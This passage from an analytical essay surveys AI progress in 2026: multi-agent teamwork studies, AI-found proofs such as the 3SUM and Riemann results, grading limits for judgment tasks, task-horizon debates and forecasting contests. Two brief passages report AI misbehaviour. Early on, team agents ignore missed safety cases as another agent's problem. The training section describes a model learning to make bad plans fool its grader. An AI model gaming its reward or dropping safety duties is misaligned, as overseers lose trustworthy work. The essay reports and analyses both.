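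The researchers traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders at emergencies. Agents with one module each were less likely to test the whole program. When they noticed missed cases, they more often ignored them or treated them as another agent's concern. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code.

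Agents that serve different people have a harder problem, because nobody has given them a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. The share of agents that did anything at all fell as the groups grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, it was 66% in groups of four and 10% in groups of 16.

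Better instructions sometimes removed the teams' whole deficit. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, each agent had to get an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebook whoever lost a place. Opus 5 teams managed both for 70.5% of patients, against 84.3% for the coordinator. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3% when Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. These instructions were specific to the clinic. The groups sharing a computing budget needed a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first, and even then the largest groups didn't match the coordinator.

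## Original results in mathematics and computer science

Speed and large numbers of copies are enough for a language model to finish work that can be divided up and checked, but they may not be enough to find a proof that specialists have looked for and missed. A new mathematical result is good evidence of expert reasoning if specialists had tried to get it and it didn't come from working through every possibility. For example, a program can find the largest known prime by testing one candidate after another, but this search takes little insight into primes.

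Mathematicians solve problems that others have posed, but they also invent methods that others can use and decide which problems are worth years of effort. Bernhard Riemann's short 1859 paper is famous for both a new way to study prime numbers and a question that number theorists came to care about more than any other.

### From contest problems to open ones

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get nine hours in total. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, and The Decoder reports that it wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Each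 problem requires a proof several pages long, according to Scientific American.

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and a gifted teenager can find one in an hour or two. In an early claim about unsolved problems, OpenAI staff announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved several posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that were already in print. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash.

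First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, ruled out that kind of mistake. Eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI systems a week to solve them. OpenAI first thought its internal model had solved six, then withdrew its claim to one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the ten had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

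In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry, the first well-known open problem that a language model had resolved. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed the number grows only slightly faster than n, but the model showed that it can grow faster than that.

By August 1 OpenAI had ten more results, on problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, and people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The company put the token cost at roughly $2,000. Willison, who takes that as the cost per problem, points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve.

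In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one.

### 372 problems in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 problems, and another 27% as solved in special cases.

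Some of these were central questions in theoretical computer science. In *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow highlights a proof of the unique games conjecture, which says that certain puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. Another result is a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps; the best previous exponent was about 2.37. Fortnow wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He also wrote that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the field's most famous question.

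About 42% of the results came with a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The Xena Project, which promotes such proofs, put the share at about 45% in November. Someone still has to confirm that each statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, and people have to check the other proofs themselves. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that the checking falls on mathematicians outside the company.

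People chose the problems, but according to Slashdot, OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. The company published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell whether the other prompts included hints.

### How the 3SUM algorithm works

The refutation of two computer science hypotheses, announced the day before OpenAI's release, is easier to judge because two specialists rewrote the proof for people to read.

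The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, looks for a pair that cancels it by moving one pointer up from the smallest number and another down from the largest. Each search takes about n steps, so the total is about n². After decades of work, researchers had made only slight improvements, and many believed that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2. They believed the same about the exponent 3 for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network.

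These beliefs mattered because researchers had tied many other problems to them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) counts 15 to 20 problems equivalent to each, so within each group either all the problems have a faster algorithm or none does. The post reprints a draft from two years earlier, in which the main reason for believing the 3SUM hypothesis is that many people had failed to find a faster algorithm.

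*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The saving is useless in practice. For 3SUM, the speedup is a factor of n^0.0008, which is about 1.02 for a list of a billion numbers, and the algorithm's overheads are enormous. Even without the overheads, the list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new method took half as long. The result matters because it proves that the supposed barrier doesn't exist.

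Earlier researchers had shown that 3SUM and shortest paths would both become faster if someone could speed up a certain calculation with tables. Let X be a table with N rows and D columns, and Y a table with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. Their product is a table with N² entries, each of which takes D multiplications. Suppose somebody needs only N² ÷ √D of those entries. If D is 10,000, that is one entry in a hundred, and calculating them individually takes

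(N² ÷ 100) × 10,000 = 100 × N²

multiplications. Known fast methods produce the whole table in about N² steps, but they can't take fewer, because they have to write down N² entries. The new algorithm takes about N² ÷ D^0.063 steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the table.

It builds on three older ideas. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating blocks of a large table as single entries allows the same trick at every level, so the savings compound. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage found a stranger saving. Take two lists of three numbers and calculate all nine products of one number from each. Then take two unrelated lists of four numbers and calculate the sum

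p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + p₄q₄.

The two jobs take 9 + 4 = 13 multiplications when done separately. Schönhage did both with ten, apart from some harmless error terms. The next year Don Coppersmith applied Schönhage's identity repeatedly to multiply long, thin tables.

Repeating the identity creates a tree in which each multiplication splits into ten smaller ones. The new step is to skip every branch that leads only to unwanted entries. This looks unpromising at first because Schönhage's sum needs all ten multiplications. An entry that uses the sum at three levels of the tree therefore depends on 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 multiplications at the bottom, while calculating that entry directly takes only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

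But each of the nine products needs only one of the ten multiplications. Each entry has one multiplication at the bottom that no other entry uses and shares the rest with other entries. If the sum is used at only one level in 19, the shared multiplications are few enough that a sparse set of entries needs fewer than N² multiplications in total.

### How new the idea was

An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead found an algorithm that made the problem easier to solve, writing 16 million tokens with no further human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT. They simplified it, replaced the model's links between problems with known ones, removed the algorithm's reliance on random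 choices and worked out further consequences. A Claude model later checked the main results in Lean.

People came up with all the older ideas in the algorithm, and the idea of skipping branches also came partly from people. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention that they had tried similar approaches with better-known identities and failed. Vassilevska Williams had been telling students since 2019 that such an approach should work, and one of them, Shyan Akmal, wrote up several failed attempts in 2023. They had not tried Schönhage's identity, whose pattern of sharing gives the count the algorithm needs.

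After the paper appeared, Vassilevska Williams tested how much the missing step mattered. She gave two public models Akmal's notes and Coppersmith's 1982 paper and asked them to refute a related conjecture. Claude Fable 5.1 did it in 20 minutes and Claude Opus 5.5 in 27, and both then extended the method to the problem behind 3SUM. Without the notes, each model failed all three attempts. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right approach, which specialists already had and the internal model found on its own. The internal model's idea was new as a result and as a combination of parts, but it was close to what the best researchers in the field had been trying.

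The result meets all the tests for expert reasoning, and the amount of computation doesn't explain it. At the previous section's rate of 240,000 tokens per workday of human thought, 16 million tokens is about 67 workdays, or roughly three months. That conversion is crude, but specialists had spent far longer than that on 3SUM.

The paper on 3SUM had named a logic problem that might need different techniques, that of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. When each condition involves three variables, the problem is called 3-SAT, and the exponential-time hypothesis held that solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Three weeks later, an OpenAI model refuted this hypothesis too, with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports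 that Anthropic then released its own proof, and that the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali quickly wrote simpler versions. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), is labeled as mostly written by AI and partly understood by people.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below a given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula is off by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the points where the zeta function equals zero.

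On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people had ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A person writing 200 lines a day would have needed more than 230 years to write that much. The next day, independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs, and it passed.

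People did more in the Riemann hypothesis proof than in the 3SUM case. Alpöge says the work began in an easier setting and that he then steered it towards another, where there was a chance of combining two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The result therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together, but doesn't show that Claude would have found the proof alone.

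Nobody yet knows how original the argument is. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize the problem partly because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, the 17 million lines contain something of the kind, but nobody has been able to extract it, so other mathematicians can't use it. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

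Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the hypothesis, without AI. He had shared a draft with other mathematicians months earlier, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it hours after Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians are still working through its 900 pages. If Masullo's proof is correct, a person could solve the problem at ordinary human speed, and Claude's part in Alpöge's proof is evidence of expert ability but not of superhuman ability.

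The date surprised almost everyone. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

### A four-dimensional sphere that isn't smooth in the usual way

Two shapes are the same in topology if one can be stretched into the other without tearing or gluing. They are smoothly the same if this can also be done without creases or corners. An exotic sphere is a smooth space that is topologically the same as a sphere but not smoothly the same. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that none exist in four dimensions, and nobody could settle it.

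An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4, 2026. The papers total about 465 pages, according to Yang Liang (2026) on the Chinese site DoNews, and disprove the conjecture in two ways. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers the existence of one exotic sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but not some broader statements in the papers, such as that there are infinitely many exotic spheres.

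The answer is a counterexample, but the model couldn't have found it just by listing candidates. Mathematicians already knew how to build spaces that might be exotic. The hard part was proving that none of the infinitely many smooth transformations turns such a space into the ordinary sphere. This requires an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two spaces that are smoothly the same, so two spaces with different values can't be smoothly the same.

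People had developed the invariants, including one by Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison writes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that one of the two arguments follows a research programme the three had worked on. It uses their "lasagna modules", which extend a tool for telling knots apart to four-dimensional spaces. The Lean proof follows the other argument, which counts solutions to certain equations from physics. After the news, Morrison started a project to check the lasagna argument in Lean as well, and invited others to use their AI systems on it. The model carried out a plan that people had formed, on a problem they had posed, and found the spheres for which it worked.

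### Where speed and volume explain the result

It is fair to say that in the recent work on elliptic curves, models beat humans only because they tried more things, faster. Elliptic curves are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution in rational numbers is x = 3, y = 5, and a simple procedure makes new solutions from old ones. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions from which this procedure can generate infinitely many others. This curve has rank 1, but curves with a high rank are extremely hard to find.

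AI-assisted searches for such curves in 2026 built on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. His approach starts from a family of curves that all have fairly high rank, then searches an enormous number of them for ones with exceptionally high rank. With better software and more computing power, researchers can find curves of higher rank, but this doesn't answer the main question of whether ranks have an upper limit.

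The October manuscripts are harder for a sceptic to dismiss. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. Most of the others are general proofs, which can't come from checking cases one at a time when there are infinitely many. They also estimate that each result took very roughly one to 20 million tokens, the equivalent of four to 83 days of human thought, and a specialist can easily spend that long on a problem.

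The yield does partly support the sceptic. About one in 11 of the problems attempted gave a result, so someone who cared about only one of them would, on average, have had a 9% chance of getting anything. If failures used as many tokens as successes, each result took between 11 million and 215 million tokens, equivalent to between nine weeks and about three and a half years of one person's thinking. Even the higher figure is no sign of blind search, because many mathematicians would be happy to solve a major open problem every three and a half years. But no mathematician could attempt 4,000 problems across most of the subject. OpenAI solved so many at once because it could run a strong solver, with knowledge of every field, thousands of times.

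Roman Sauer's comments in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) show why mathematicians find originality hard to judge. Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in the model's solutions to two October problems that he considers as far apart as problems can be. The trick was his, but neither he nor anyone else had seen that it applied to these problems. He said he was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". In the same collection, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the new results, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, was science fiction.

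Vassilevska Williams sees the 3SUM result differently, and thinks Claude could find it only because of the field's accumulated work and intuitions. Both views are compatible with the evidence. Mathematicians also rely on their predecessors, and Sauer remarks that most of them have only a few tricks, which they reuse. A model that knows everyone's tricks can try combinations that no single person would think of. This advantage comes partly from breadth, but recognising which combination will work, and then proving that it does, is what mathematicians ordinarily mean by reasoning well.

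Speed and volume alone therefore do not explain the models' advantage on 3SUM or on many of the October results. They do explain it on elliptic curves, and they partly explain why so many problems were solved in one day. No model in these cases has yet invented a method that other mathematicians have taken up, as they took up Strassen's and Riemann's. The results are only weeks or months old, so that could change as people read them.

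### What remains open

No progress was reported on more than 3,600 of the problems OpenAI gave its model in October. As of late November, the unsolved Millennium problems included P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the mass gap part of the Yang–Mills problem.

Many smaller questions related to the new results are also open. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not speed up the four-number version of 3SUM. They also don't know whether a computer can tell in fewer than about n² steps if any three of n points in a plane lie on one line. Researchers can no longer cite the 3SUM hypothesis as evidence that it can't.

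## Judgment where no quick check exists

Judgment here means choosing well when feedback is slow, hard to get or disputed. It takes judgment to decide which experiment to run, whether a report is ready to send, or whether an argument is any good. A program or a few specialists can check whether a proof is right, but most decisions at work can't be checked that way. A research director who gives a team six months to pursue an idea may wait a year to learn whether it was worth pursuing, and never learns what the team would have found with a different one.

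### Why training reaches judgment slowly

Reinforcement learning, which gave models much of their skill in mathematics and programming, needs a reward for every attempt. A program can test a piece of code in seconds. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to plan research projects, with eight attempts at each of 10,000 planning problems. If an expert needs an hour to assess each plan, one pass through the problems takes 80,000 hours, or about 44 years of one person's full-time work. Carrying out the plans to see which succeed would take far more work and delay the first rewards by months.

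Experts also disagree about how good a plan is. Suppose each expert's rating is the plan's true quality plus an independent personal error. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.36, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with either expert's at only 0.6, the square root of 0.36. A model trained on one expert's ratings would learn that expert's errors along with the quality of the plans. Averaging several experts' ratings reduces this problem but multiplies the cost of rating each plan.

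Developers can save money by training a second model to imitate the experts' ratings and using it as the grader. If 10% of plans are good, and the grader accepts all of those and 5% of the bad ones, about 69% of the rewarded plans are good. But training favours whatever the grader accepts, and this grader is much easier to fool than a proof checker, so the first model may learn to make bad plans look convincing. If the grader ends up accepting half of the bad plans, only 18% of the rewarded plans are good.

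Recent progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up on tasks without automatic checks. Another measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. This may be because models take that test without external tools, a setup that developers hadn't recently focused on in training. A shortage of older data also makes a change hard to detect.

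### Work that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

A program that runs correctly may still be badly documented or hard for others to maintain. In 2025 METR measured how much automatic tests miss. It gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time.

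METR then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found that the project couldn't accept any of them without substantial further work. Four had passed the tests, but one of these had a fault in its main function, three had inadequate documentation, and none included enough tests of its own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, a third of the time the whole job had taken.

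The sample is very small, and one of METR's researchers warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously. If half of all passing submissions were usable, four in a row would still be unusable about 6% of the time. The two projects also have high standards, and the model is much weaker than models of late 2026. Still, most of the faults were in things the model could do. It could write documentation when asked, but it didn't reliably do so when only the project's standards called for it.

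### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported on models' performance on METR's usual software tasks and on tasks that can't be scored automatically. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They were also improving on the hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level.

One of these tasks is to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers rate the design. A good evaluation is hard to design because it has to measure the intended ability, be difficult enough to distinguish between strong models, and leave no shortcut to a high score. A designer may not discover a shortcut until a weak model uses it months later. In another task, models score philosophical arguments, and METR compares their performance with people's.

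The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The summary also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

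These findings on evaluation design may be compatible, since a design can be competent without anybody wanting to use it. If METR's bar is for acceptable work, the best models have just about reached it but have yet to contribute anything its researchers would adopt. A different organisation might have found some of the designs useful, since METR's staff know the field's existing evaluations better than almost anyone.

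Missing information is a less likely explanation for the result on philosophical arguments, because the text usually states an argument's premises and conclusion. A model that scores an argument inaccurately has probably misjudged how well the premises support the conclusion, or how much an objection matters. Some of the difference could also be a matter of taste, since no one can look up the correct score.

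Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A model's horizon on software tasks comes from hundreds of automatically scored attempts, but a researcher has to spend time rating each evaluation design.

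### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

In *The jagged frontier*, a November 2026 report on its own research staff, OpenAI measured how often agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely between types of work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) presents the 46% figure as a sign that AI development could speed up.

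Researchers choose which tasks to delegate and presumably keep many that they expect an agent to fail, so the 46% figure is presumably higher than it would be for a random sample of their work. But as agents improve, researchers try them on harder tasks, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the progress. If researchers had given agents the same mix of tasks in March and in the autumn, the improvement might have been larger.

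Leaving out tasks with unclear results can also distort success rates. OpenAI's September charts of agents' success did this, as The Rundown AI pointed out at the time. If 20 of every 100 tasks have unclear results and agents succeed on 46% of the other 80, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Tasks that require judgment are the most likely to have unclear results, so leaving out unclear results removes much of the work this section covers.

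In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A three-hour task can be harder for such a system than a three-day task with clear instructions and a measurable goal, because the shorter task may depend on knowing what a colleague meant. This may explain why the system needs help with half of the three-hour tasks it receives. OpenAI also said that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

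### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasters have greatly overestimated the length of tasks AI can complete in a real company. He uses OpenAI's report and a similar one from Google to estimate the length of task that agents at each company complete 80% of the time. He then compares these estimates with those derived from benchmarks.

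Naam bases his benchmark estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. He converts this score into an equivalent time horizon on METR's tasks. The table shows how many times longer these estimates are than the companies' internal horizons.

| Source of the longer estimate | Compared with OpenAI's horizon | Compared with Google's horizon |
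|---|---|---|
| METR horizon for the matching model | 33 times | 41 times |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| METR horizon for the leading models on September 1 | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row's estimate is 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data of this kind when they built their models, but he thinks they should now update those models.

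METR had warned of a gap like this in its original 2025 study of time horizons, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong essay *The length of horizons*. The study scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Its longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On one set of tasks, each additional kind of messiness lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points, after accounting for task length. If that continued beyond the tasks METR tested, going from 3.2 to 9 would lower the success rate by about 47 points.

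### How large the gap really is

Naam lists three objections to his argument, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. This matters most for the largest ratios. METR's measurements, which don't depend on the ECI, gave the best public models horizons of up to 27 hours in November at 50% success. At 80% success the horizon is usually a quarter of that or less, so under seven hours. Naam's estimate at 80% is 26.7 hours, about four times as long, which suggests that converting from the ECI overestimates the horizons of the strongest models or that his estimate includes models METR didn't test. His figure of 33 is the better one to use because it implies a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours, much closer to METR's result.

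Even a ratio of 33 overstates the difference in difficulty. Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, and OpenAI's 12-minute horizon falls within that range. Most of the increase in difficulty happens between 30 minutes and 6.6 hours, a factor of only 13. ErnestScribbler also estimates that uncertainty in the human times behind the horizons could change the ratio by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction.

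A large Anthropic lead over OpenAI and Google can't explain the first row of the table, because that row compares each company's model with the same model's estimated score on METR's tasks. A lead would matter if agents at Anthropic did much better on real work than OpenAI's. But Anthropic would have to be five doublings ahead, or about 18 months at METR's current rate, to account for a 33-fold difference, and public test scores show no lead close to that size.

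The best outside evidence on Anthropic is incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that no bottleneck it saw would prevent further acceleration. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

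Progress can double even if agents have poor judgment. By Amdahl's law, researchers who spend half their time deciding what to do would finish twice as much work if agents did the rest instantly, while still making every decision themselves. METR's assessment is therefore compatible with Naam's figures. Naam is right that Anthropic should publish data like OpenAI's.

The strongest objection is that some tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to improve a result that can't get any better. No person could succeed at such tasks either, but even a small share of them can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. If success falls with task length as in the earlier example curve for METR's horizons, with β equal to 1, then making 10% of tasks impossible halves the 80% horizon. At 15%, the horizon falls to a quarter of its original length, because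 agents must succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. At 20%, agents can't reach 80% overall, however short the tasks are. The 50% horizon falls by only 30% when 15% of tasks are impossible.

Something like this seems to be happening in OpenAI's figures. The agents fail 54% of tasks that take about three hours, and they still fail 20% of tasks that take 12 minutes. On a curve that fits both points, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times that, which is a large gap but far smaller than a factor of 33. Many of the failures on short tasks must have causes other than length, such as unclear instructions, missing information or impossible requests.

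Familiarity with the project could explain much of the 12-fold gap. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI appears to measure tasks by how long they take its own researchers, who know their projects well. In 2025, METR compared outside contractors with the maintainers of a piece of software on a few of METR's own tasks, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might therefore count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale.

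Naam's claim about slow growth also depends on the 80% threshold. The odds of success on tasks of two to four hours rose from about 0.30 in March (23 successes to 77 failures) to 0.85 in the autumn. With β equal to 1, the 50% horizon grows in proportion to the odds, so it became 2.9 times as long. On the shallower curve that fits OpenAI's figures, it became about six times as long. If the later figure is for October, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would make it about 3.8 times as long. The length of task that agents at OpenAI can complete half the time thus seems to be growing about as fast as METR's trend predicts, while the length they can complete reliably seems to be growing much more slowly.

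Naam is therefore right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't justify handing a model 27 hours of ordinary work. But his evidence doesn't show that METR's trend is wrong for the tasks it covers. His largest ratios reflect models' weakness in judgment together with differences in context, impossible requests and an uncertain conversion.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting gives the best evidence that models are not generally bad at judgment. A forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence about elections, wars or prices, and may wait months for the answer. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI forecasters are usually leading models with extra software that takes them through a long research process. They are slower and more expensive than an ordinary chatbot because they do more work on each question.

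The website Metaculus runs both of the main contests between people and machines. One of them, the Metaculus Cup, is open to everyone. On August 20, 2026, a bot led the summer cup with 661 points, a person was second with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the final standings in September, and that no AI had won the cup before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

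In the other contest, Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, it takes the natural logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the professionals' figure from the bots', and multiplies the result by 100. If the professionals gave that outcome 50% and the bots gave it 41%, the bots score about −20. The table uses results from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

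| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Professionals' lead statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

A lead of 0.26 points is about the difference between giving the right outcome a probability of 50% and one of 49.9%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. The result is also compatible with a true lead of about six points for either team, so it doesn't prove that they are equal. Even a six-point lead would be far smaller than the professionals' lead in the spring of 2025.

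The professionals are still ahead as individuals. Four of them outscored every bot in the summer of 2026, and they took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The cup has different human entrants, and its scoring probably rewards covering many questions and updating forecasts often, which is tedious for a person and easy for software. Winning the cup shows that AI can beat a large field of volunteers and professionals under those rules, which is easier than beating the best person on each question.

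Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.1 against the professionals because the weaker bots pulled down the average. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported a similar tie between AI and skilled forecasters on its ForecastBench test. Alexander also met a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Stories like this are weaker evidence than the contests, since people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it.

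Forecasting requires judgment, but unlike in most other work that does, everybody eventually agrees on what happened. Developers can train a model on thousands of questions whose answers are already known, provided the model can't look them up. Forecasting contests therefore show that models can learn to judge well when feedback is slow but clear. They are weaker evidence about work such as designing an evaluation, where experts may never agree on the best answer.

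### Ability, context or training

The gap in judgment is closing, and it has closed furthest in forecasting, where the professionals' lead almost disappeared within a year. METR's staff, by contrast, still hadn't received an AI-designed evaluation they considered useful. OpenAI's agents are in between. Their success rate doubled in about seven months, but they still fail or need help on more than half of the three-hour tasks.

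Context seems to matter most for the tasks at OpenAI. An agent that has never attended the team's meetings is at the same disadvantage as a new employee, however good its judgment. To test this, researchers could give agents and outside experts the same instructions and records, and time both on the same tasks. If the agents did as well as the outsiders but worse than the team's own researchers, better access to the project's history would help more than a better model.

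The models of 2026 probably lack ability at scoring philosophical arguments and designing evaluations. Missing context can't explain why they score philosophical arguments less well than people do, and it doesn't explain their poor evaluation designs very well either, because a lot of writing about AI evaluations is public. Training is the most likely reason, since developers have rewarded models for correct answers millions of times and for good taste far less often. The progress in forecasting suggests that the lack isn't permanent, although nobody has isolated how much of that progress came from training on forecasts and how much from better reasoning in general.

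AI companies could apply the same approach to research. They have records of thousands of past experiments, so they can ask a model to predict which ones worked and reward it for being right, without rerunning any experiments. But the records cover only experiments that somebody thought worth running, so a model trained on them would learn little about the ideas everyone had rejected.

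## What earlier writers expected of superhuman AI

The models of late 2026 prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove, but they still need help with half of the three-hour tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. Few earlier writers expected that combination, though several predicted parts of it.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

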